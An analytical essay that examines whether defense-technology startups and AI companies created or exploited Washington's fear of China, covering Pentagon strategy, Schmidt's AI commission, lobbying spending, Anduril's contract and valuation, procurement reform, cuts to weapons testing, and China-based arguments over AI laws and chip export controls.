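The defense startups do not appear to have invented the China threat, since official warnings mostly came before their campaigns. Pentagon leaders were worried about Chinese military technology by 2014, three years before Anduril was founded, while the companies' best-known manifestos and advertisements date from the 2020s.

### Which warnings came first

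The Pentagon's early worry led to the Third Offset Strategy of 2014 and 2015. In Pentagon usage, to "offset" an enemy is to make up for its numbers with better technology. The United States had offset the Soviet army with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and again with guided bombs and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, wanted to do the same to China and Russia with AI and autonomous machines. According to *The rise of the military-technology complex*, a history the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in July 2026, the strategy also made officials accept that private companies were now developing much of the technology the Pentagon needed.

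The Pentagon went looking for sellers. In April 2015 the defense secretary, Ash Carter, gave a speech at Stanford about rebuilding ties with Silicon Valley and announced a new Pentagon office there. Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, two of the office's first leaders, later wrote that talk of defending the liberal order might not have moved the skeptics in the audience, "but they did care about money".

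| Year | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld says Pentagon rules drive businesses away | |
| 2003 | | Karp, Thiel and others found Palantir |
| 2014–2015 | The Pentagon launches the Third Offset Strategy and opens its Silicon Valley office | |
| 2017 | China publishes its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Luckey starts Anduril; OpenAI tells US officials about a Chinese AGI project |
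| 2018 | A new US defense strategy ranks competition with China and Russia above terrorism | Mark Zuckerberg warns the Senate about Chinese competitors |
| 2019 | Defense Secretary Mark Esper asks technology companies to help with military AI | |
| 2021 | Schmidt's AI commission reports; Admiral Davidson gives his six-year warning about Taiwan | Executives sit on Schmidt's commission |
| 2022–2023 | | Anduril publishes its mission document; Wang testifies to Congress |
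| 2024 | The US-China commission proposes a "Manhattan Project" for AGI | Sankar publishes *The Defense Reformation* |
| 2025 | | Wang takes out his "AI war" advertisement |

China's AI plan is unlikely to have been the main cause of the 2018 defense strategy, which came out six months later. The Pentagon's worry about China predated the plan and covered missiles and ships as well as software. The plan's targets were largely economic, including an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) by 2030.

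The firms' complaint about Pentagon bureaucracy is even older. Donald Rumsfeld made it in a speech on September 10, 2001, but the next day's attacks diverted the department's money and attention. Erin Dumbacher, who co-wrote *Out of Ammo*, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Pentagon fell behind in new technology largely because it was paying for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

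Other companies used the China argument in public before startups did. Transformer found a sponsored article from 2017 in which the older contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the technological contest with China to the space race. The next year Zuckerberg, whose company was in trouble over the misuse of its users' data, told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors.

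The order of events is strong evidence that the startups did not create Washington's fear of the Chinese military, but much weaker evidence about how far they have spread it. Wang's advertisement in The Washington Post could reach many people who would never read a defense strategy. Palantir and Scale AI also cited China when they pressed for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI, and the department's request rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. But officials such as Esper were pushing in the same direction, so the increase does not show whose warnings mattered.

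By contrast, a company was citing the fear of losing a race to AGI when it asked for money in 2017, seven years before an official commission took it up.

### Eric Schmidt's commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Schmidt as its chairman. Its 15 members included Safra Catz, the head of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In its final report in 2021, the commission wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties to commercial suppliers.

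Schmidt had a lot of money in the industry. Winters (2022) reports in *Playing Both Sides* that he was an early investor in Rebellion Defense and that his disclosure of possible financial conflicts ran to 38 pages, far longer than those of the other commission members. CNBC found that he made several direct investments in AI startups while he was chairman. It found no sign that he had broken ethics rules or the law, according to a copy of its article on the news site Newsio, and the commission was meant to consist of people from the industry. After the commission closed, Schmidt's disclosure to the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) still listed Rebellion among the companies he directed or advised.

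A commission without these interests would probably have warned about China too. The commission's vice chairman, Robert Work, had argued for the Third Offset years earlier as a government official. He already held these views when he joined the board of Raytheon, now RTX, in 2017.

The members' interests are more likely to have affected what they recommended. An executive who sells cloud computing has little reason to ask whether the Pentagon needs to buy more of it. Outsiders could not easily examine the question at first, because the commission kept its meetings and records closed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group where Winters was a lawyer, sued and won a court order to open them. The documents it obtained included an outside group's presentation that framed American AI policy as direct competition with China. Winters is a critic with his own policy to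 promote, because the center wanted binding limits on AI, which the commission did not recommend.

The commission boasted that its work had inspired hundreds of bills. The Pentagon's budget request for AI a little more than doubled by 2024, a smaller increase than the commission wanted.

Schmidt's other investments complicate the claim that he profited from fear of China. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* found that in 2019 his foundation put almost $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm with many AI holdings. That November, two weeks after his commission warned Congress about Chinese AI, he told a former deputy foreign minister in Beijing that the United States should treat China as a competitor and not an enemy. His commission later described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" that showed what the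 West was up against.

The $17 million investment in Chinese AI gave Schmidt a reason to play down the threat, but he had a stronger reason to play it up. The money belonged to a nonprofit foundation and was a tiny fraction of his fortune, while the policies his commission recommended would have helped the American companies he owned.

### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins with a proposal that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would also give the project's supplies a "DX rating", the government's highest priority, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before any others.

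The commission had little evidence that China was running such a race. Its almost 800-page report to Congress mentions AGI only a handful of times, mainly to recommend that America pursue it. The commission also left the goal unclear, defining AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", a much higher standard. Congress therefore could not easily tell when the project had succeeded.

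One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to Alex Karp of Palantir. Martina and Tong (2024) gave both jobs when they quoted him as saying that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg had influence over the commission's technology work, since he co-chaired the February hearing recorded in *Current and Emerging Technologies in the U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). He later became an under secretary of state.

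But Helberg had one vote out of twelve. Leaders of both parties had appointed the members, who approved the whole report unanimously, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024). Palantir didn't create the commission's suspicion of China, either. Congress set up the commission in 2000, three years before Palantir existed, to monitor how trade with China affects national security. The commission has kept up its warnings since 2024, and its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control the technology behind AI.

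Palantir's stake in the proposal was also indirect. It would probably benefit from any large increase in government spending on AI, but it is not one of the companies trying to build AGI, and most of the money would go to those companies and their data centers. Helberg's conflict of interest was real and public, but it poorly explains why eleven other people voted with him. More likely, a body created to look for dangers from China accepted a claim about one without asking for much proof.

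The commission can only advise, and the government often does not act on its recommendations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Still, the proposal gave companies an official endorsement of the race to AGI that they could quote.

In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun its own AGI project. The officials did not endorse the claim, and one dismissed it as a sales pitch. OpenAI got the billions it wanted from Microsoft instead of the government, starting in 2019. The only public accounts of this are press reports of what officials remember, and Altman may have believed what he told them.

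An intelligence officer who hears a company's claim about a Chinese program can look for secret evidence and discount the claim if none turns up. Members of Congress have less access to that evidence and less time to check it, and newspaper readers have no access and no time. A company with a weak claim therefore does better to make it in public, as long as nobody with access to the intelligence contradicts it.

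### What the companies spend in Washington

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI companies' spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees gave about 60 percent more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy. In the last fiscal year, the Pentagon earmarked over $5.8 billion for its work with the nine companies, or about $750 for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

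That ratio is not a rate of return on lobbying, because the nine companies were chosen for having recently won an award from the Pentagon's AI office or for owning a large stake in a company that had. A list chosen that way will always show a lot of income. A fair test would include companies that lobbied and won nothing, such as Rebellion when it missed its big contract. The nine also didn't have to be startups or sell mainly to the military. Earmarked money has only been set aside, so the companies may not have received it yet.

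Another limit of lobbying records is that companies must report which bills and issues they lobbied on, but not what arguments they used. A company that spent a million dollars talking about China would file much the same form as one that spent it talking about the cost of drones.

The records also leave out people who influence policy from inside the government. Marc Andreessen and Palantir's Theo Wold sit on the board that advises the Pentagon on defense policy. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI. They don't cover election spending either. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, launched a political fund that has raised over $100 million, although it was set up to fight AI regulation rather than to sell weapons.

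The primes still operate on a much larger scale. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts their spending on influence in the hundreds of millions of dollars and the AI companies' in the millions. The primes receive about a third of the money the Pentagon commits to contracts each year. In an article for Common Dreams, William Hartung lists what each of the five received between 2020 and 2024, from $81 billion for Northrop Grumman to $313 billion for Lockheed Martin. His figures add up to $770 billion, slightly less than the total he gives. The five therefore averaged about $154 billion a year between them, roughly 27 times what the Pentagon earmarked for the nine AI companies.

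Palantir's sales to the Pentagon have grown by an average of 50 percent a year over the past decade, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. Yet the Pentagon's recorded payments to Palantir since 2008 total at least $1.4 billion, which is what Lockheed received about every eight days. The true total may be much higher, because public databases leave out some newer kinds of agreement.

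So far the startups have raised more from investors than they have earned from the military. Venture investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook. The top 100 venture-backed companies receive under 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, or less than $9 billion a year. The Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry association, gives a much higher figure for investment in 2025, counting $86 billion in its own top 100 companies alone. Its total includes private equity as well as venture capital, and the two organizations evidently define the industry differently.

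### What a $20 billion contract is worth

In March 2026 the Army signed a contract with Anduril that was valued at $20 billion in many headlines. The U.S. Army (2026) described that figure as the "maximum potential value, not an obligated amount". The contract runs for five years, and the Army can extend it for another five.

The Army's contract with Anduril sets prices and terms in advance, so any federal buyer can order the company's products without negotiating again. According to the contract notice, quoted by DefenseScoop, the government will decide on funding with each order. Only an order obligates money, and Anduril earns the revenue as it delivers. The first order was for $87 million, less than half a percent of the $20 billion ceiling. Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026) reports that Matthew Steckman, Anduril's president and chief business officer,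 told reporters there was "no money attached" to the contract, after he had received messages congratulating the company on making $20 billion.

Some future orders under Anduril's contract won't be new business, because it replaces more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements the company already had. If buyers spent the full $20 billion evenly over ten years, Anduril would receive $2 billion a year, slightly less than its total revenue in 2025. Palantir has a similar deal with a $10 billion ceiling.

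| Anduril figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Army contract, March 2026 | Up to $20 billion | The most the government may order in ten years |
| First order | $87 million | What the government ordered at the start |
| Revenue, 2025 | $2.2 billion | Sales to all customers |
| Funding round, May 2026 | $5 billion | New money for the company |
| Valuation, May 2026 | $61 billion | The price of the whole company implied by that round |
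| Share sale, October 2026 | Up to $1.3 billion | Cash for current and former employees |
| Valuation, October 2026 | $90 billion | The price of the whole company implied by that sale |

The valuations are the largest of the realized figures, but they are not income. Dina (2026) explains in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* that in October employees were selling shares they already owned. Anduril received nothing from the sale. Its value on paper rose by $29 billion in five months because buyers were willing to pay more for a small part of the company.

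At $90 billion, Anduril is worth about 41 times its 2025 revenue. Lockheed was worth $130 billion in July (Jeans and Wang, 2026, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*), less than twice its annual sales of more than $70 billion. If investors priced Anduril as they price Lockheed, it would need sales of about $50 billion a year to justify $90 billion. A company that grows faster or earns higher profits deserves a higher multiple, so Anduril may need less. But its shareholders still need the Pentagon to spend a great deal of money on its products, and to keep believing in the danger that would justify the spending.

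### Other reasons for the boom

China is only one of several explanations for the investment. Garfinkle attributes the boom to the wars in Ukraine and Iran, the success of Palantir and Anduril, and an oversupply of venture capital, and does not mention China. Aaron Jacobson, a partner at the venture firm NEA, told her that ten or fifteen years ago investors found it hard to believe a defense startup could succeed, and that Palantir and Anduril had changed their minds. Trae Stephens of Founders Fund said that funds with too much money were bidding up prices to win deals from each other.

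The timing fits none of the explanations perfectly. Venture investment in defense technology roughly tripled between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, to about $17 billion, and rose much more slowly over the next year. The biggest jump came before the 2026 war with Iran and about two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Official alarm about China was ten years old by then, so it does not easily explain a sudden jump. But the companies had become more vocal, with Sankar's theses in October 2024 and Wang's advertisement in January 2025. Donald Trump had also just won an election with the support of several of their investors. A single very large deal can also distort a quarter's total, so the timing is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

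Depleted weapons stockpiles explain higher military spending better than they explain the rise of the startups, because refilling them helps RTX and Lockheed first. Startups benefit only if the Pentagon decides to fill part of the gap with cheaper weapons.

Cheaper technology would have encouraged new weapons companies whatever China did. Phones and hobby drones made small motors, cameras and batteries cheap, and commercial AI made it easier to recognize objects in video. European companies had access to the same parts. Helsing, a German startup that sells military AI and drones, based its sales argument on Russia and reached a valuation of about €12 billion in 2025. Its rise shows that a defense startup can flourish without the China threat, though it may still need a threat of some kind.

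The war in Ukraine influenced even Anduril's new contract. The first order is for software that links sensors and weapons to stop hostile drones. The Army-led task force behind it had recently visited Kyiv, and DefenseScoop reports that the visit supported its push for a shared command system. China would also use drones in a war, but the task force could justify this purchase without the prospect of a war over Taiwan. By contrast, the Air Force explicitly linked its drone wingmen to China. The Navy is paying up to $2.9 billion toward Anduril's Maryland shipyard to speed up production of submarine parts, which matter most in a conflict with another naval power.

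### How to isolate the effect of the China argument

One way to measure the effect would be to sort the startups' contracts by the enemy the military cited when it asked Congress for the money. If the China argument drives sales, purchases justified by China should have grown faster than those justified by Ukraine, Iran or the defense of bases at home. The test's weakness is that officials choose the justification they expect to work, and officers who want drones for any reason have learned to mention China. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, on this "open secret": "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

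An experiment could get around that problem. Researchers could give congressional staff the same description of a drone, including its price and test results, and vary only the reason for buying it. Staff would be assigned at random to read that the drone would help deter China, that it had worked in Ukraine, or that it would save money. Any difference in support would then come from the argument. However, the experiment would measure what staff say about a hypothetical purchase, not how Congress votes on a real one that brings jobs to a member's district.

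Share prices could help show whether the China threat makes Palantir more valuable to investors. Its shares trade every day, so a researcher could compare how they move after news about Taiwan with how they move after news about Ukraine or Iran, and subtract the movement of technology shares in general. This would not work for Anduril, whose value becomes public only when it raises money or lets employees sell their shares.

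Events in 2026 provided a rough version of such a test. In March the intelligence agencies publicly said that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. If investors in Anduril had been counting mainly on an invasion that year, the company should have become less attractive, but its valuation doubled two months later. The United States was fighting Iran at the time, however, and Jeans and Wang link investors' enthusiasm to that conflict, so the war may have hidden any effect of the agencies' statement. Investors may also have been betting on a long rivalry rather than an invasion in 2027.

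The best evidence would be the Pentagon's own records of why it chose each product. An internal memo might show that a program manager picked Lattice because it performed well in a trial, or that a senior official overruled the testers because of a briefing about China. Historians used the CIA's files to answer similar questions about the missile gap, but they had to wait decades to see them.

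## How the China argument is used against procurement rules and AI regulation

Companies cite China to argue against two different sets of rules. One governs how the Pentagon buys weapons and exists to protect taxpayers and soldiers. The other, much of it still only proposed, would govern how companies develop and release AI for everyone else. A good argument for loosening one set doesn't justify loosening the other. For example, the need to buy drones faster has no bearing on whether a chatbot needs a safety test.

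Defense startups and their backers have concentrated on procurement rules, and especially on other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most standard contracting rules. Sankar told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the Pentagon should become more comfortable using them. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Eric Schmidt recommended them to the Pentagon in 2019, and Andreessen Horowitz promoted them in a 2025 blog post.

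### How an other transaction agreement works

NASA first used these agreements in the 1950s to compete in space with an earlier rival, the Soviet Union. Congress let the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, try them in 1989, and later extended them to the whole Defense Department and to prototypes. The change that mattered most to startups was a passage of fewer than 150 words in the defense law for 2016, which encouraged the Pentagon to move a successful prototype straight into production.

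GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by the congressional watchdog now called the Government Accountability Office, describes the legal conditions. A typical purchase goes like this:

1. The Pentagon describes a problem, and companies pitch solutions in short papers, slides or videos.
2. Officials check that the project meets at least one of four conditions: a "nontraditional" contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part; all the significant participants are nontraditional or small businesses; industry shares the cost; or a senior official approves the project because of exceptional circumstances.
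3. The two sides negotiate terms from a blank sheet of paper, including who will own the intellectual property.
4. The company builds and tests the prototype.
5. If the prototype succeeds, and the company won the first agreement in a competition, the Pentagon can order production from it without holding another.

A company of any age or size is "nontraditional" if it has not had to apply the Pentagon's cost-accounting standards under a contract in the past year (Liang 2025, *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*). GAO therefore counts Microsoft as nontraditional.

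| | Standard contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Mostly fixed by federal regulations | Open to negotiation |
| Cost information | Company may have to follow government accounting standards | Only what the agreement requires |
| Ending the deal early | Government can end it alone; the company generally cannot | Some agreements let the company withdraw too |
| Losing bidders | Can file a protest | Rights are unclear, and one judge's 2025 ruling in their favor does not bind others |

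The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they totaled $18 billion. But most of the growth in spending came between 2016 and 2021, when the annual total rose from $1.8 billion to nearly $17 billion after adjusting for inflation, partly because the Army used the agreements to develop a COVID vaccine.

In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made other transactions and commercial solutions openings the default way to buy software, and the next month President Trump ordered a general preference for them. Spending through these methods did not jump. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* found mixed results over the two quarters around the order, and GovSpend's *Other Transactions (OTs)* reports that the federal total for other transactions fell slightly in fiscal 2025, to $18.3 billion.

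Established contractors as well as newcomers have received money through these agreements. Ten recipients accounted for 57 percent of what the Pentagon committed through them between 2021 and 2024. Four of the ten are established contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and another four manage consortia, groups of companies that share out projects among their members. Palantir and Anduril are not on the list, though they may have received money through a consortium.

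A prime contractor can qualify by bringing in a nontraditional partner. In August 2025, for example, a Navy center awarded prototype work on a nuclear-armed cruise missile through a consortium. Four of the awards went to traditional contractors and one to a nontraditional firm.

### Months saved and results unknown

The agreements save time. One official told GAO that companies took one to two months on average to submit proposals after the Pentagon asked for them, compared with three to six months under a standard contract. One team saved more than three months by hearing proposals in person instead of reading them. These savings matter a great deal to a startup that must raise money every year or so, but less to the balance of power with China, because developing a weapon takes years. The Army, for example, spent four years on prototypes of its TITAN targeting station.

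The Pentagon cannot show what it has gained overall from these agreements. Its inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that it did not know how many it had, what they were worth or which had led to production. GAO found similar gaps in 2025. In one report to Congress, the Pentagon listed 48 entries as standard production contracts that had grown out of prototype agreements, but only seven were standard production contracts. Congress receives a yearly list of the agreements, but the public does not.

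Because the records are bad, neither the companies asking for more of these agreements nor the officials who now prefer them can cite a success rate, though bad records don't show that the agreements work badly.

GAO examined 18 weapons projects that began with other transaction agreements and found that ten had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts as they moved toward production. Officials liked the flexibility of the agreements while a design was changing, but wanted to see a company's costs before they bought in quantity. One official who had signed one of these agreements for production thought the government would have gotten a better deal under a standard contract. The sample covers only Army and space projects, so officials in other services may have different views.

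Microsoft's headset for soldiers shows the risk of moving into production early. The Army gave the company a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion to adapt its commercial augmented-reality headset. The headset had hardware and software problems, and the Army cut the program back after committing about $1.4 billion. A standard contract might not have prevented this. Pentagon officials told GAO that a well-written agreement can't make up for a badly planned purchase.

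### What Hegseth changed in November 2025

In a speech at the National War College on November 7, 2025, Hegseth announced a much broader overhaul. The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists three memorandums that accompanied it, and the details are in the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*. The main changes are:

- The Pentagon will abolish the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, under which officials had to approve detailed requirements before a service could develop a new weapon.
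- A single executive will manage a group of related programs and be able to move money between them.
- Buyers will favor products that are available quickly, even if they don't meet every requirement.
- Fewer contracts will require the government's own accounting standards or detailed data on a company's costs.
- The military services will oversee most of their own testing.

The first of these will take time. *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, notes that the memorandum only begins to dismantle the system. Still, the founders got much of what they wanted. Sankar had long asked that managers be able to move money quickly, and startups had often blamed the requirements system for the valley of death.

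China was one of several reasons for the overhaul. In the strategy's introduction, the department refers to "our adversaries" without naming any. CSIS's *What to Expect from Secretary Hegseth's November 7 Speech* attributes the changes both to a threat environment "paced by China" and to the weakness of American industry. Rumsfeld had complained about the same bureaucracy in 2001, so many of these ideas would have had supporters even without a Chinese buildup.

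The best China-based argument for procurement reform comes from researchers who don't sell weapons. CSET thinks American leaders should reform their own system because the PLA regularly buys experimental AI on deadlines of three to six months. But those purchases were mostly small trials of software and sensors. They give the Pentagon good reason to try more products quickly and drop the failures, but little reason to relax price checks on billion-dollar orders.

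Hegseth said the Pentagon would take more risk in procurement so that its forces would face less risk in war. Three days before the speech, Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had warned that putting speed first means accepting higher costs, lower performance or both. That may still be the right choice, since a drone with three-quarters of its planned range that arrives before a war is worth more than a perfect one that arrives afterwards. But to make that choice, someone has to find out the drone's actual range and how much it should cost.

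The Pentagon expects competition to keep prices down. Julia Gledhill of the Stimson Center, another think tank, warns that without detailed accounts the government can't effectively challenge a company that overcharges. Competition is a reasonable substitute for accounts as long as a second company could win the order. But under an other transaction agreement, the competition may end with the prototype. If the Pentagon also asks for less cost data, its negotiators will have neither a rival's price nor the company's own costs to judge an offer by.

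The strategy partly addresses this by telling programs to keep two suppliers until production begins, but officials can waive the requirement. The Air Force's Sentinel nuclear missile is an example of the risk of having one supplier. Boeing decided not to bid in 2019, which left only Northrop Grumman, and the cost has since risen 81 percent above the 2020 estimate. But the Air Force bought Sentinel under a standard contract, so the program doesn't support keeping the old system either.

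Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon buying under President Obama, encouraged other transaction agreements in some cases but thinks they are an ideal way to arrange sweetheart deals. Much depends on who negotiates them. Officials in one part of the Pentagon told GAO they had turned down some requests for production agreements because they had too few experienced staff. This supports Mullins's complaint about the 1990s, when the government cut procurement rules and procurement staff at the same time.

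### The shrinking test office

Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The services run most tests themselves, and the office checks whether those tests are realistic and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office. GAO figures quoted in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) put its authorized civilian posts at 126 before the order and 30 after it. The testing office has since recovered slightly, and the tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show at least 45 posts in January 2026. They also show that it oversaw 265 programs in 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO found several reasons for this drop, so the staff cuts may explain only part of it.

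Hegseth said that the cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office would save $300 million a year and that some of its work was redundant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). The strategy adds that the Pentagon wants fewer people managing tests and more people running them. That is a sensible aim, and GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. But GAO also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they didn't know. The office lost access to its main collection of test data for about two months.

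*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who gave another reason for the cuts, unrelated to efficiency or China. They said the office was cut at least partly because it planned to oversee tests of Golden Dome, Trump's missile shield.

The office pays the least attention to the fastest-moving programs. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one fast-track route were on the office's list in February 2026. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to cover more of them. GAO also reported concerns that the services might be using fast-track programs to avoid realistic tests.

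*Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes GAO's warning about "undocumented shortfalls", meaning faults that nobody has recorded. The public will also find it harder to learn about recorded faults, because by the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of its weapons testing office's unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the department defends its cuts to the office, worth about 0.03 percent of the defense budget, as a way to save money.

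The need to hurry doesn't justify these cuts. In a separate report in December 2025, GAO advised the Pentagon to bring testers in early and test each version of a weapon during development, which is how software companies like to work. If war with China is close, the military has less time to discover that a drone fails under jamming. Independent tests would also help a startup with a good product, because a buyer who can't compare results will find it safer to choose a well-known company.

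### China in the fight over AI laws

Most of the companies that cite China against AI laws don't make weapons, but they share some investors with companies that do. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz, which also backs Anduril and Shield AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill. The site warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

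Safety tests cost money and can delay a release. Whether they would end America's lead depends on how long they take and how far behind China is, and the slogan left out both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated reason was that it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses, so the veto is weak evidence that the warning about China worked.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters said that without the ban, America would lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, which suggests that invoking China doesn't always get a policy passed.

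The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, made the narrower argument that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American companies and let China surge ahead. Fifty different sets of rules would be a burden, especially for a small company. But a single national law would also solve that problem, and the House's ban did not come with one. The argument is a reason to regulate at the federal level instead of the state level, and it doesn't address how strict the rules should be.

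The companies made the same case to the Trump administration in March 2025, when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply cited China in support of every request. Google's was milder, describing a "global AI competition" in which policy decisions would determine the outcome. The final plan, published that summer, opens by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It promises to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws and speed up government purchases of AI, particularly by the Pentagon.

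The plan included much of what the companies had asked for, but the administration was already heading that way. Trump had revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day in office, nearly two months before OpenAI and Google replied. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had proved Trump right. DeepSeek released the model the same day Trump revoked the order, so it can hardly have been the reason.

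Leading the Future, the political fund that Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman launched in August 2025, promises to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The phrase could cover almost any rule that slows an American company down, but also selling advanced chips to China, which some technology companies support.

### Would weaker safeguards make America safer?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether dropping safeguards would help a country win the AI race. Most critics of the race say that it is exaggerated or that cooperation would be better, but Abiri sets aside whether there is a race. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that dropping safeguards would help a country win, and says that this belief rests on three false promises.

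The first promise made for trading safety rules for speed is a lasting lead over China. Abiri replies that AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that gave up safety rules for speed would make a permanent sacrifice for a few months' advantage.

A shrinking gap can also support the opposite conclusion. A two-month safety test would hardly matter if American companies were two years ahead, but it would use up most of a three-month lead. Abiri's answer works if AI is like most technologies, where a brief lead wins some customers and little else, but not if, as the dominance doctrine holds, a lead of a few months at the right moment could decide everything. But anyone who accepts that doctrine should also want strong security rules, since a thief who copied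 the leader's model would erase the lead.

The second promise is that fewer rules mean faster innovation. Abiri writes that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and draws on research about environmental regulation. One review of that research found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. This is evidence against the claim that regulation ruins an industry, but it doesn't show that rules speed companies up. Abiri also credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD, but both companies also benefited from generous subsidies. AI laws differ too much to generalize about their effect on innovation. Publishing required test results could take a company days, while a licensing system might hold up a model for a year.

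The third promise is greater national security. Abiri expects deregulation to weaken it, first by helping adversaries spread disinformation, then by making biological weapons easier to build, and eventually by leading to the use of AGI systems that nobody can control. In each case, the country that removed its safeguards would be among the victims.

This part of the argument is in some tension with the first. If AI abilities spread within months, a terrorist blocked by an American model could soon use a Chinese one with weaker safeguards. American rules would then protect Americans only for a while, unless China adopted similar ones. Even a delay would have some value, because the most capable models have usually appeared in the United States first, and a few months would give hospitals and software companies time to prepare. Rules against losing control of an AI system don't depend on China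 in the same way, because an accident in an American laboratory would harm Americans whatever China did.

Abiri makes a good case that speed and security are different, but the claim that "each one is false" is too strong. Some safeguards would slow American companies, and a few might not be worth the delay. The companies that invoke China rarely say how many weeks a particular rule would delay them, which a legislator would need to know.

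### Tighter chip controls or looser ones

The China argument can also support more regulation. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since called for tighter controls. In a 2024 essay he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly while denying its rivals key chips. He has warned that if China built powerful AI first, it could overtake America economically and militarily.

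Nvidia calls the export controls on chips "misguided". Sacks says that America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack", and he would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give Beijing a reason to build its own. Each side's position suits its business, since Nvidia would like to sell to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that need the chips.

Both sides agree that America must stay ahead of China, so that premise can't settle their dispute. They disagree about whether AGI is near and whether the controls hold back Chinese AI more than they encourage Chinese chipmaking. If AGI is near, denying China chips for three years could be decisive, but if AI will spread slowly through the economy, market share may matter more. On the effect of the controls, CSET found the PLA looking for American-designed chips and concluded that looser controls would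 help China's military, but the few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 suggest that Beijing is determined to build its own industry in any case.

The chip controls also affect the case for safety rules at home. In 2026 Trump signed an order that asks companies to voluntarily let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Congress could go further and make every company wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

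Critics accuse Palantir and Anduril of selling the remedy for a danger they describe, and a leading laboratory that supported such a law would face the same accusation. The accusation would have some force, because a rich company can handle delays and paperwork more easily than a small rival can. But the delays would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models.

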